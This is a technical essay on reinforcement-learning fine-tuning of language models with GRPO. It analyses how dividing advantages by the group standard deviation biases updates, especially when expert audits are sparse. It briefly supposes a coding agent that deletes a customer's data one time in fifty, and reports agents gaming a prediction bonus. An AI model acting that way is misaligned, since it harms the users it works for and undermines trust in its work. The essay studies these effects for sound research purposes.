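Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO partly because of this reweighting and partly because of a separate objection concerning completion length. They call the reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias". A prompt that the model almost always or almost never solves has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges the prompt's update. They note that reinforcement-learning implementations usually normalize advantages over a whole batch, so that all prompts share one divisor, whereas GRPO uses a different divisor for each prompt.

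To see what this does over many groups, let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. The policy gradient is $\nabla p = \mathbb{E}[r s]$, and only successes contribute to it, so the average of $s$ among successes is $\nabla p/p$. Since $s$ averages to zero over all completions, its average among failures must be $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The expected difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar s_+ - \bar s_-] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

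This is the same for every $k$ between 1 and $G-1$. Whatever the number of successes in the group, the expected GRPO update is a positive multiple of $\nabla p$, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With full labels and 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cannot make a single prompt's average update point towards worse answers.

The argument holds only if the reward takes exactly two values. In a group of two completions, standardization gives the same pair of advantages whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.9, so a difference of 0.1 counts as much as a difference of 1. If an expert grades answers on a scale, dividing by the standard deviation can change the average direction of the update even when the expert grades every completion.

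In a large group, $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the expected update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Mean-centring alone gives the update $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the probability of solving the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each prompt's update by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt solved half the time and about 4.6 for one solved 5% or 95% of the time.

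### The arcsine objective

If the expected update is no longer the gradient of the success rate, it may be the gradient of something else. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found what it is. The derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the large-group update is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

GRPO then maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$. The result assumes a large group and one update per batch of fresh completions, so that clipping has no effect, and it ignores the KL penalty.

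Both functions increase with $p$, so a model that solves every prompt perfectly is optimal under either one. They differ when the model has to trade prompts against each other or when training stops early. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the first objective, and so does raising it from 50% to 55%. Under the arcsine objective, the increase from 5% to 10% adds 0.19, while the increase from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. This weighting is a bias if the goal is to raise the plain average, but it may be useful if the goal is mainly progress on hard problems. However, the same formula also gives extra weight to prompts that the model already solves 95% of the time.

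Statisticians have long used the arcsine function for a different purpose, to stabilize the variance of an estimated proportion. For a fixed number of trials, the variance of the estimate depends on the true proportion, but the variance of its arcsine transform is nearly constant. Thrampoulidis and colleagues regard the connection between this property and stable training as an open question.

They also show that dividing by the standard deviation is only one of many possible weightings. For any increasing function $F$ of the success rate $p$, a trainer can multiply the mean-centred advantages by $F'(\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the group's observed success rate. With large groups, this maximizes the average of $F(p)$. Choosing $F(p) = p^a/a$ with $a$ below 1 favours hard prompts without favouring easy ones. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by $1-\hat p$ also reduces the weight of easy prompts.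 Wanting to concentrate on hard prompts is therefore a weak reason to choose the standard deviation in particular.

### How large the reweighting is

The effect on a real training set depends on how many of its prompts lie near the extremes. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a success rate recorded from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. They treated each prompt as having a single parameter, its log-odds of success. The size of the expected update is then proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it.

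Prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time account for 13.9% of the total update size under mean-centring and 24.7% after dividing by the standard deviation. The contribution from prompts solved between 40% and 60% of the time falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

These figures are for very large groups. At the usual size of eight the shift is much smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0%. One reason is that a group of eight often contains no example of the rare outcome and so contributes nothing. A prompt with a 5% success rate, for example, produces no success in about two-thirds of its groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a prompt gets 54% of its large-group GRPO update, compared with 93% for a prompt solved half the time. Combined with the mean-centred updates, these fractions imply that dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of the 5% prompt relative to the 50% prompt by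 a factor of 1.33 at $G = 8$, and by 2.3 in the large-group limit.

They then simulated the effect on learning with 6,000 artificial prompts, whose starting success rates were drawn from Big-Math. The simulation ran for 150 steps with groups of eight. By the end, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. DAPO's rule of resampling groups with identical outcomes was faster still, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

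The simulation checks the formulas more than it tests language-model training. Each artificial prompt has its own parameter, so training on one doesn't affect another, and there is no text to generalize from. Every prompt can also reach 100% under either objective, so the difficulty weights affect only the speed of learning. Dividing by the standard deviation at least doubles every advantage in a group of eight, so part of GRPO's lead could come from larger steps alone unless the learning rates compensate.

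### The case for dividing

The best theoretical defence of dividing by the standard deviation is that it adapts the step size to each prompt. In gradient ascent, the gradient is reliable only over a short distance, which shrinks as the surface curves more sharply. If $L$ bounds the curvature, a standard step size is $1/L$. A single learning rate for all prompts has to be small enough for the prompt with the sharpest curvature, which makes it needlessly small for the others.

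Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that, in a simplified model, the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Prompts with success rates near 0% or 100% therefore have low curvature and allow longer steps. But a step also moves the model to where the curvature may be higher. They show that, within the distance a step can cover, the curvature is at most a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore keeps the step within the safe range, whereas dividing by the variance would account only for the curvature at the starting point.

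From this they derive a guarantee on how quickly the gradient shrinks towards zero as training settles at a stationary point. The guarantee is better for GRPO than for mean-centring when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. If all prompts had the same success rate, that rate would have to be below 20% or above 80% to meet this condition. The condition is easier to meet when prompts vary in difficulty, and it held throughout the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter runs.

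The proof relies on several strong assumptions:

- Each prompt has exactly one correct completion.
- The model's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from the normalizing term.
- The trainer uses exact gradients and knows each prompt's true standard deviation.
- An update on one prompt does not affect any other.

The first assumption fits poorly with tasks that need an expert, where many different essays or programs may be acceptable. The third is already doubtful with eight scored completions, and a trainer with only one audit in the group has much less information.

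The bound can also be well above the actual curvature. In the toy model with one log-odds parameter, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, which has zero curvature at 50%, where the bound is highest. Because the theorem compares two guarantees, it does not prove that GRPO is faster in any particular run.

Ge and colleagues tested some of this on real models. They used Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters, as a proxy for curvature. Its correlation with reward variance was 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training, and almost zero when they measured them at different points. This supports a moderate link between variance and curvature. The gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular at the start of training, as the proof requires, but overlapped increasingly as training went on.

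### Controlled comparisons

An experiment to test the effect of dividing by the standard deviation should change only that divisor. Dr. GRPO also removes the length division, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

The obvious alternatives to dividing by the group's own standard deviation are not dividing at all and using one divisor for the whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which introduced the Lite PPO recipe, distinguishes group-level from batch-level normalization. The group-level formula takes the mean and standard deviation from one prompt's completions. The batch-level formula, which a method called REINFORCE++ uses, takes both from all completions in the batch. A shared divisor removes the difficulty weights because it rescales every prompt equally. But the batch-level formula also changes the baseline, so comparing the two formulas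 directly tests two changes at once.

Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the group mean in every arm and varying only the divisor. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with groups of eight completions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which they split into easy and hard parts. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 256 problems from MATH, a harder set, and they measured its accuracy on those same problems. All scores are percentages averaged over three random seeds.

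| Divisor | 1.5B, GSM8K easy | 1.5B, GSM8K hard | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, MATH training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |

For the smaller model, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave the best result on all three tests, 2.1 to 4.2 points higher than without division. Scores varied between seeds by about 0.4 to 1.5 points, so the improvement is probably real. The comparison used the learning rate that best suited the undivided rule, which, if anything, should have favored that rule over GRPO. The rules performed alike for the first 100 steps. On the hard problems, the gap then widened to about seven points by step 300 and narrowed to about three by the end.

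For the larger model, the three rules finished within 0.7 points of each other, which is roughly the variation between seeds. Ge and colleagues note that with eight completions, dividing by the standard deviation can change one prompt's weight relative to another's by at most a factor of 1.5, as the table of factors above shows. Their optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels any factor common to all prompts. But both facts also apply to the smaller model, so they cannot explain why the two models' results differ. Ge and colleagues think the results differ because the larger model already solved 68% of its problems before training, which left few prompts to reweight, and those were similar in difficulty.

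In a separate run on harder MATH problems, the 7B model scored about six points higher on problems from AMC, a mathematics competition, than it did with no division, and two points higher than with the batch divisor. That run adds little evidence because it had one seed per rule and a small test set.

The best score in the larger three-seed experiment, 87.1, came from IS-GRPO, a variant that keeps the division but samples prompts with probability proportional to their estimated standard deviation. A prompt with twice the standard deviation is chosen twice as often, but its update is divided by a number twice as large. These effects cancel, so the expected update again points along the gradient of the plain average success rate. The result therefore supports spending samples on prompts with mixed outcomes, but it isn't evidence that the arcsine objective is better.

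*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning model of that name, also compares normalizing within the group, normalizing within a minibatch, and not normalizing. The choice made no significant difference to test performance or the growth in answer length. Mistral's researchers adopted minibatch normalization, citing the concern about easy and hard questions.

These experiments suggest that dividing by the standard deviation matters fairly little when every answer is either right or wrong and a program checks them all. It may help a small model on problems of mixed difficulty, and none of the comparisons showed serious harm.

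### When outcomes are random

Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect when the same completion can earn different rewards by chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an event, using data that recorded only whether the event occurred. The reward was the log-likelihood of the outcome: $\log \hat p$ if the event occurred and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it did not, where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability. On average this reward is highest when the prediction equals the true probability, so a model that maximizes it should end up well calibrated, meaning that events to which it assigns 70% happen about 70% of the time.

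Their first experiment was a deliberately simple simulation of 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, and a "model" chose one of 99 predictions from 0.01 to 0.99. They compared standard GRPO with GRPO without the division, RLOO, and PPO, an older method that uses a critic. The three alternatives learned the right probabilities, but standard GRPO learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it.

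The calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency) was 0.239 for GRPO and 0.002 for the same method without dividing by the standard deviation. Changing the number of updates per batch and the strength of clipping made almost no difference, so the division caused the higher error.

The second experiment trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells, with rewards based on a large set of laboratory results. On genes not seen in training, GRPO's calibration error was 0.292. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the error was 0.036, close to RLOO's 0.040 and PPO's 0.038. GRPO was also worse at ranking likely effects above unlikely ones, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for the others, where 0.5 is chance.

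Accuracy hardly changed in either experiment. It depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so predictions of 99% and 70% count as the same answer. Anyone monitoring accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

The biology experiment probably makes GRPO look somewhat worse because Bereket and Leskovec tested it at the same late point in training as the other methods, although its reward on validation data had begun to fall early on. An earlier version might have been less overconfident. But stopping early would only hide the tendency toward overconfidence, and the simulated model shows its eventual effect.

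A short calculation shows why this happens. All predictions in a group answer the same question, so they are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the predictions cluster around $m$ with a small standard deviation $\delta$. If the event occurs, the rewards are $\log \hat p$, which has slope $1/m$ at $\hat p = m$, so their standard deviation is about $\delta/m$. If it does not occur, their standard deviation is about $\delta/(1-m)$.

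Now take a prediction that is higher than the group's average by a small amount $\varepsilon$. When the event occurs, it beats the mean reward by about $\varepsilon/m$, and when it doesn't, it falls short by about $\varepsilon/(1-m)$. Let $p$ be the true probability. Under mean-centring the expected advantage is

$$p\,\frac{\varepsilon}{m} - (1-p)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-m},$$

which is zero when $m = p$. The model settles on the true probability. With the division, each term first loses its own scale:

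$$p\,\frac{\varepsilon/m}{\delta/m} - (1-p)\,\frac{\varepsilon/(1-m)}{\delta/(1-m)} = (2p-1)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

The formula no longer contains the current prediction $m$. Each outcome now pushes the prediction up or down with the same strength, so the more common outcome determines the direction. If the true probability is 70%, the expected advantage of a slightly higher prediction is $0.4\,\varepsilon/\delta$ whether the current prediction is 70% or 95%, so training keeps pushing the prediction up.

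At $m = 0.95$, the rewards change 19 times as steeply when the event does not occur as when it does. This steep penalty for being confident and wrong should restrain the model, but it also spreads out the group's rewards, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels it. Bereket and Leskovec derive a more general version of the formula, with a separate divisor for each outcome, and their numerical estimates show the same drift. They find a similar distortion when they calculate the advantages for another common reward, the squared error of the prediction.

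This is a more serious fault than the difficulty bias, which changes the weights of different prompts but keeps each prompt's average update in the right direction. Here the division changes which answer to a single prompt the model learns to prefer. The earlier guarantee fails because the rewards take more than two values and the divisor is random. Rewards that are correct on average no longer ensure that the average update has the right direction, since the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages.

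Random audits also make a completion's recorded reward and its group's standard deviation depend on which completions are audited, even if the expert's verdicts are fixed. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore introduce a systematic error even if every recorded reward has the right average.

The analogy is limited because one random outcome affects a whole group in these experiments, whereas each completion in a scattered audit has its own draw. Bereket and Leskovec's rewards also vary continuously with the prediction, while an audit under the $r/q$ rule with 0/1 verdicts records only 20 or 0. The group-standard-deviation identity still holds when recorded rewards have just two possible values, if audited successes replace successes in the identity. It no longer applies when partial credit, a baseline subtracted before weighting, or an audit rate that varies between completions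 adds more values.

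## Dividing by the standard deviation when one completion is audited

At an audit rate of 5%, 83% of the groups of eight completions that contain any audit contain exactly one. At most one recorded reward in such a group differs from zero, so the model can learn from the expert's verdict only through that reward. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's size and keeps only its sign.

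### The size of the reward cancels

Let the recorded rewards be $(v, 0, \dots, 0)$ with $v \neq 0$. The group mean is $v/G$, so the audited completion lies $(G-1)v/G$ from the mean and every other completion lies $-v/G$ from it. The standard deviation, with $G$ in the denominator of the variance, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{v^2}{G} - \frac{v^2}{G^2}} = \frac{|v|\sqrt{G-1}}{G}.$$

The distances and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to $|v|$, which cancels in the division:

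$$A_{\text{audited}} = \operatorname{sign}(v)\sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\frac{\operatorname{sign}(v)}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

Here $\operatorname{sign}(v)$ is +1 for a positive reward and −1 for a negative one. For a group of eight the arithmetic gives:

| Recorded reward $v$ | Standard deviation | Audited / other, mean-centred | Audited / other, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.175 / −0.025 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
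| 20 | 6.61 | 17.5 / −2.5 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2,000 | 661 | 1,750 / −250 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| −2,000 | 661 | −1,750 / 250 | −2.65 / 0.38 |

With $G-1$ in the denominator of the variance, the standardized advantages become $(G-1)/\sqrt G$ and $-1/\sqrt G$, or 2.47 and −0.35 for $G=8$. The formulas in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) give the same two numbers for one success and seven zeros. That paper starts from groups in which every answer is correct and adds artificial zero-reward answers to create a contrast. Each added zero raises the advantage of the correct answers, but a larger advantage does not improve performance. Recording unaudited completions as 0 inflates the advantage in the same way. With $G$ in the denominator of the variance, a lone audited success gets 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64, although the expert has judged only one completion in each case.

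The small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator barely reduces the audited completion's advantage. It divides the advantage by $1 + \epsilon/\sigma$, so with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ the advantage falls by 0.15% when $v$ is 0.2. The advantage would halve only if $v$ were about 0.0003, which corresponds to a verdict of 0.000015 at a weight of 20.

### The objective becomes an average sign

Suppose the expert audits exactly one completion per group and picks it uniformly at random. If that is completion $i$, the group's update is

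$$\hat g = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(r_i)}{G}\Big(\sqrt{G-1}\; s_i - \frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}\sum_{j\neq i} s_j\Big).$$

As with mean-centring, the other completions' terms average to zero, which leaves only the term in $s_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(r)\,s] = \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(r)].$$

The last step applies the ordinary policy-gradient identity with $\operatorname{sign}(r)$ in place of $r$. So when only one completion in a group is audited, GRPO raises the probability of a positive verdict minus the probability of a negative one. The constant factor is 0.33 for a group of eight.

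If verdicts are 0 or 1, $\operatorname{sign}(r)$ equals $r$, so the expected update points along the gradient of the success rate. The constant is also the same for every prompt, so the update doesn't have the difficulty bias that occurs with fully scored groups.

If each completion has its own 5% chance of being audited, some groups will contain several audits. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to analyze these groups by rewriting the expected GRPO update as a plain policy gradient with an "effective reward". This reward is based on the average advantage a completion receives over the groups it could appear in. With 0/1 verdicts and one audit rate for all completions, all successes share one effective reward and all failures share a lower one. The expected update is therefore a positive multiple of the gradient of the success rate, however many audits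 a group contains.

The division doesn't change the noise much either. At a 50% success rate and a 5% audit rate, the average squared advantage is 11.2 with the division and 11.1 with mean-centring alone, when both are rescaled so that the expected update equals the true gradient. A project can leave the division on for pass-or-fail verdicts at a uniform audit rate.

### Graded verdicts

Suppose the expert gives grades, and the model can behave in two ways on some prompt:

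| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual verdict | +1 (98% of the time) | +0.5 (90%) |
| Other verdict | −100 (2%) | −0.1 (10%) |
| Mean reward | −1.02 | 0.44 |
| Mean sign | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Behaviour A could be that of a coding agent that does neat work but deletes the customer's data one time in fifty. Behaviour B scores 1.46 higher than A under the true objective but 0.16 lower under the sign objective.

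For a model that chooses A half the time, with the log-odds of A as its only parameter, the true gradient is $0.25 \times (-1.46) = -0.365$. The expected GRPO update from lone audits is $0.33 \times 0.25 \times 0.16$, or about +0.013, so training pushes the model towards A until it stops choosing B. Raising the penalty can't prevent this, because the standardized update is the same for penalties of 1, 100 and one million, even though B is better under the true objective once the penalty exceeds 27.

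A grading scale with only positive grades causes a different problem. If the expert grades from 1 to 5 and the project records $r/q$, every lone audit has the sign +1, so the audited completion gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it earned a 1 or a 5. The mean sign is 1 whatever the model writes, so its gradient is zero. The updates from these groups therefore average to zero, but each one still reinforces an arbitrary completion.

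Subtracting a guess $b$ before weighting changes the sign objective to the average of $\operatorname{sign}(r-b)$. With $b = 3$ on the five-point scale, the model learns to earn a 4 or 5 and avoid a 1 or 2, instead of learning nothing. For 0/1 verdicts, any guess strictly between 0 and 1 gives the update the right direction and lets failed audits contribute to it.

But dividing by the standard deviation turns the guess into a threshold for what counts as a good answer, so a bad guess can now introduce bias, where before it added only noise. Setting $b = 0.6$ in the example above puts every verdict on B below the threshold, so B's mean sign falls to −1 while A's stays at 0.96.

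Discarding reward magnitudes can be sensible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, which uses only the ranking of rewards within a group. It does so because developers train reward models on pairwise comparisons, so a gap of 0.6 points may reflect a real difference between some answers and mean nothing between others. An expert's −100 can be just as arbitrary. But a useful ranking requires several graded answers to the same prompt, and a group with one audit has one grade and seven placeholder zeros. After division by the standard deviation, the sign of the audited completion's advantage shows only whether its grade was above or below zero.

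### Unequal audit rates

The same cancellation removes the weight $1/q$. A success audited at a rate of 50% should count twice, and one audited at 5% should count 20 times, but either gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only audited success in its group.

Suppose the expert audits 50% of the short answers to a prompt and 5% of the long ones, and that short answers succeed 50% of the time and long ones 90%. With the weights intact, short answers average 0.5 and long ones 0.9, so training favours long answers. After the division, training favours whichever kind produces more audited successes. A short answer produces $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ on average and a long one $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$, so training now favours short answers because the expert reads more of them. This happens even with 0/1 verdicts, so the reassurance about pass-or-fail grading applies only when the audit rate is uniform.

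When audits with different weights share a group, standardization preserves part of the effect of the weights. For recorded rewards of 2, 20 and six zeros, the standardized advantages are −0.11, 2.63 and −0.42, so the update slightly lowers the probability of the success with the smaller weight. Mean-centring alone also gives that success a negative advantage on this draw, but without the division by the standard deviation, the errors cancel over many draws.

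Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels weights applied to whole prompts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that, with a KL penalty, training for pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds) has the same optimal policy as ordinary training with every reward for a prompt multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$. Here $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. For $k = 4$, the multiplier is 2.9 when $p^*$ is 10% and 0.004 when it is 90%. Because the multiplier is the same for every completion in a group, it also scales the group's standard deviation, so GRPO's division cancels it. Subtracting the mean without dividing preserves it.

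### Several audits in one group

The advantage of an audited success also depends on how many other successes in its group happened to be audited. By the formula for $k$ successes among $G$ completions, each audited success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. In a group of eight, that is 2.65 for a single audited success, 1.73 each for two, 1.29 for three and 1.00 for four. A second audited success therefore lowers the advantage of the first by 35%. With mean-centring alone, the reduction is 14%, from 17.5 to 15, and it averages out because it comes from subtracting another completion's reward.

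When the expert audits several completions in a group, the standardized advantages keep some information about the size of the scores, but in a group of eight none can exceed $\sqrt 7 \approx 2.65$ in absolute value. Suppose the expert audits two completions and gives them −100 and +1, which the project records as −2,000 and +20. The disastrous completion gets an advantage of −2.65, the same to two decimals as if it were the only one audited. A completion with a minor fault would also get −2.65 if it were the only one audited in another group. The good completion gets 0.40, only 0.03 more than the 0.37 that each unread completion gets.

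If a project leaves unaudited completions out of the group, a single audited completion produces no update, as explained earlier. With two audited completions, the rewards are equally far from their mean and the standard deviation equals that distance, so the better completion always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 (or ±0.71 with the sample standard deviation). *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* states that, for any group of two, the division keeps only the sign of $r_1 - r_2$.

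The expected update then raises the probability that a completion beats another from the same model. In the example with graded verdicts, A's verdict beats B's 98% of the time, so comparing pairs also trains the model towards A.

### Experiments on reward magnitude

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct test of this cancellation. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld and added a small bonus for predicting the next observation. Early in training, every attempt in a group often failed the task, so the bonus supplied much of the variation in reward. If the bonus dominates that variation, its coefficient cancels in the division by the standard deviation, just as $v$ does.

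Wang varied the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend, and all three runs collapsed, finishing with success rates of 0% or 1%. The agents had learned to stay in predictable situations. Removing only the division, with the bonus still in place, restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

This is strong evidence that lowering a coefficient cannot weaken a reward that GRPO standardizes. It is weaker evidence about collapse under audits, because the agents could game the prediction bonus and Wang found that variation in a reward did not cause collapse by itself. Wang's software also pooled every step of every attempt into one group of up to 200 values. A single nonzero reward in a group of 200 would get an advantage of about 14.

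*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the single-reward case from a recommendation system. Several people on Reddit answer each request, and one possible reward for a suggested title is the share of them who named it. If one list in a group of eight contains a title that one person in 40 named, and the other lists score zero at that position, the title gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One training run with this reward diverged on a 3-billion-parameter model, whose KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps.

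With controls on list length, however, a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally and performed as well as it did with a 0/1 reward. In that setup, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave better results than dividing by the batch's, so the researchers treat the amplified single vote as a worst case. The damage is also more limited than with the graded verdicts above, because a vote can only count in a title's favour. Losing the number of votes changes the emphasis between good titles but doesn't reverse a preference, as losing the size of a penalty can.

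With reward-model scores, the division causes a different problem: it can amplify tiny differences. *TreeRPO* (2025) points out that rewards of (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51) produce identical standardized advantages. If scores that close together differ mainly by chance, the division amplifies this noise into a full-sized update. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise that is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

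In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the division while training an 8-billion-parameter model on such scores. The model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. On creative-writing prompts it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. For mathematics with 0/1 rewards, the division had little effect. The division could cause the same problem with an expert's fine-grained marks, since it makes a lone mark of 0.01 count as much as a lone mark of 1.

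### Removing the division

Without the division, the earlier proof for mean-centring holds for any verdicts and any known audit rates. Training therefore favours B in the graded example, and the weights of 2 and 20 keep their ratio.

Dividing by a constant chosen before the audits is equally safe, because it only rescales the learning rate. At a 50% success rate and a 5% audit rate, the standard deviation of the recorded 0/1 rewards is 3.12. Dividing by 3.12 gives a lone audited success an advantage of 5.6 and every other completion −0.8. The constant mainly helps keep the reward signal in proportion to other terms in the loss, such as a KL penalty.

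The standard deviation of the current batch can behave quite differently from such a constant when few completions are audited. Li, Jiang and colleagues point out that one group has only a small influence on it, which is reasonable for their 384 lists per step and rewards between 0 and 1. But in a batch of 800 completions with 40 audits, the standard deviation of the recorded rewards is 4.4 if all 40 earn +1, and 71 if one earns −100 instead. The larger divisor reduces the weight of all 40 audits, including the −100, by a factor of 16. A team that wants an adaptive divisor should compute it from earlier steps.

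*TreeRPO* proposes dividing by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. This divisor is positive only when the mean is between 0 and 1. With one audited success recorded as 20, the mean is 2.5 and the divisor is $2.5 \times (-1.5) = -3.75$, so the success gets an advantage of −4.67 and training makes it less likely.

Removing the division also removes the adaptive step size that Ge and colleagues defend, but little is lost when only one completion is audited. Their argument holds only if the standard deviation reflects how often the model succeeds on a prompt. In a group with one audit, the standard deviation is $0.33\,|v|$, so it reflects the size of a single verdict instead.

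The main drawback of recording the size of verdicts, rather than only their signs, is larger variance when those sizes differ greatly. If the model chooses A and B equally often, the average squared recorded reward at a 5% audit rate is about 2,010, compared with 20 if the project recorded only signs. Nearly all of the difference comes from the −100 verdicts. The expert gives one of these per 2,000 completions on average, so about two-thirds of steps with 800 completions contain none. On those steps the verdicts favour A. When a −100 verdict does occur, its recorded reward of −2,000 pushes the model strongly the other way.

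In the one-parameter model without a baseline, the average update reaches twice its standard error after about 15,000 completions and 750 audits. Gradient clipping would make training smoother by shrinking the steps that contain the disasters, which could bring back the preference for A.

Auditing suspicious completions more often reduces the variance better. Suppose a log check flagged every case of deleted data and nothing else, and the expert read half of the flagged completions and 5% of the rest. The expert would read 5.45% of all completions instead of 5%, and each disaster found would be recorded as −200 instead of −2,000. The project would then need about 1,600 completions for the same precision. A real check would miss some cases, so the gain would be smaller. The update must also preserve the weights of 2 and 20, so the method works only without dividing by the standard deviation.

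## Handling groups whose recorded rewards are all equal

At a 5% audit rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no audit. All eight completions then have a recorded reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick call a group with equal rewards a silent group. Several popular remedies for silent groups assume that the model succeeded every time or failed every time, which is true when a program scores every completion. Under random audits, a silent group usually means that none of its completions were audited.

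### Silent groups with full labels

If every reward in a group equals $c$, the mean is also $c$ and every centred reward is 0, so standardization would divide 0 by 0. Standard implementations set the advantages to 0 in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The group still contributes to the loss through its other terms. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. With no reward signal, the KL penalty dominated the updates.

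For a prompt with success rate $p$, the probability of a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight completions, the chance that all rewards are equal is 0.8% for a prompt solved half the time and 43% for one solved 10% or 90% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math problems and found that 59% of groups would be silent at $G = 4$, 44% at $G = 8$ and 17% at $G = 64$. Of groups of eight drawn directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were silent. They count 11.2% of the problems as silent at every group size, because the model solved none or all of its 64 recorded attempts. That figure is probably too high, since a prompt with a true success rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row more than half the time.

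The share of groups whose rewards are all equal can be even higher during training. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), it was 74% for groups of four on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Xu and Ding (2025) report in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* that the share rose from about 60% to over 80% as they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

Larger groups help hard and easy prompts most. For a prompt solved 10% of the time, going from eight completions to 16 cuts the share of groups in which all rewards are equal from 43% to about 19%. A prompt solved half the time rarely produces such groups even with eight completions. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the large-group GRPO update takes 11 completions for a prompt solved half the time, 36 for one solved 10% of the time, and 69 for one solved 5% of the time.

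Groups with equal recorded rewards do not explain all slow learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 hard prompts that improved slowly in training. Of these, 35 had produced groups with mixed rewards at least as often as the average learnable prompt.

### Silent groups under audits

With 0/1 verdicts and the $r/q$ rule, a completion has a nonzero recorded reward only if it is good and the expert audits it, which has probability $qp$. The formula for silent groups still applies, with $qp$ in place of $p$. At a 50% success rate, about 18% of groups of eight are active (not silent) if the audit rate is 5%, where $qp$ is 2.5%, and 3.9% are active if the audit rate is 1%.

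| Labelling rule, groups of eight | Active groups, $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every completion labelled | 57% | 99% | 57% |
| Scattered audits at 5%, $r/q$ or 0 | 3.9% | 18% | 31% |
| Scattered audits at 1%, $r/q$ or 0 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
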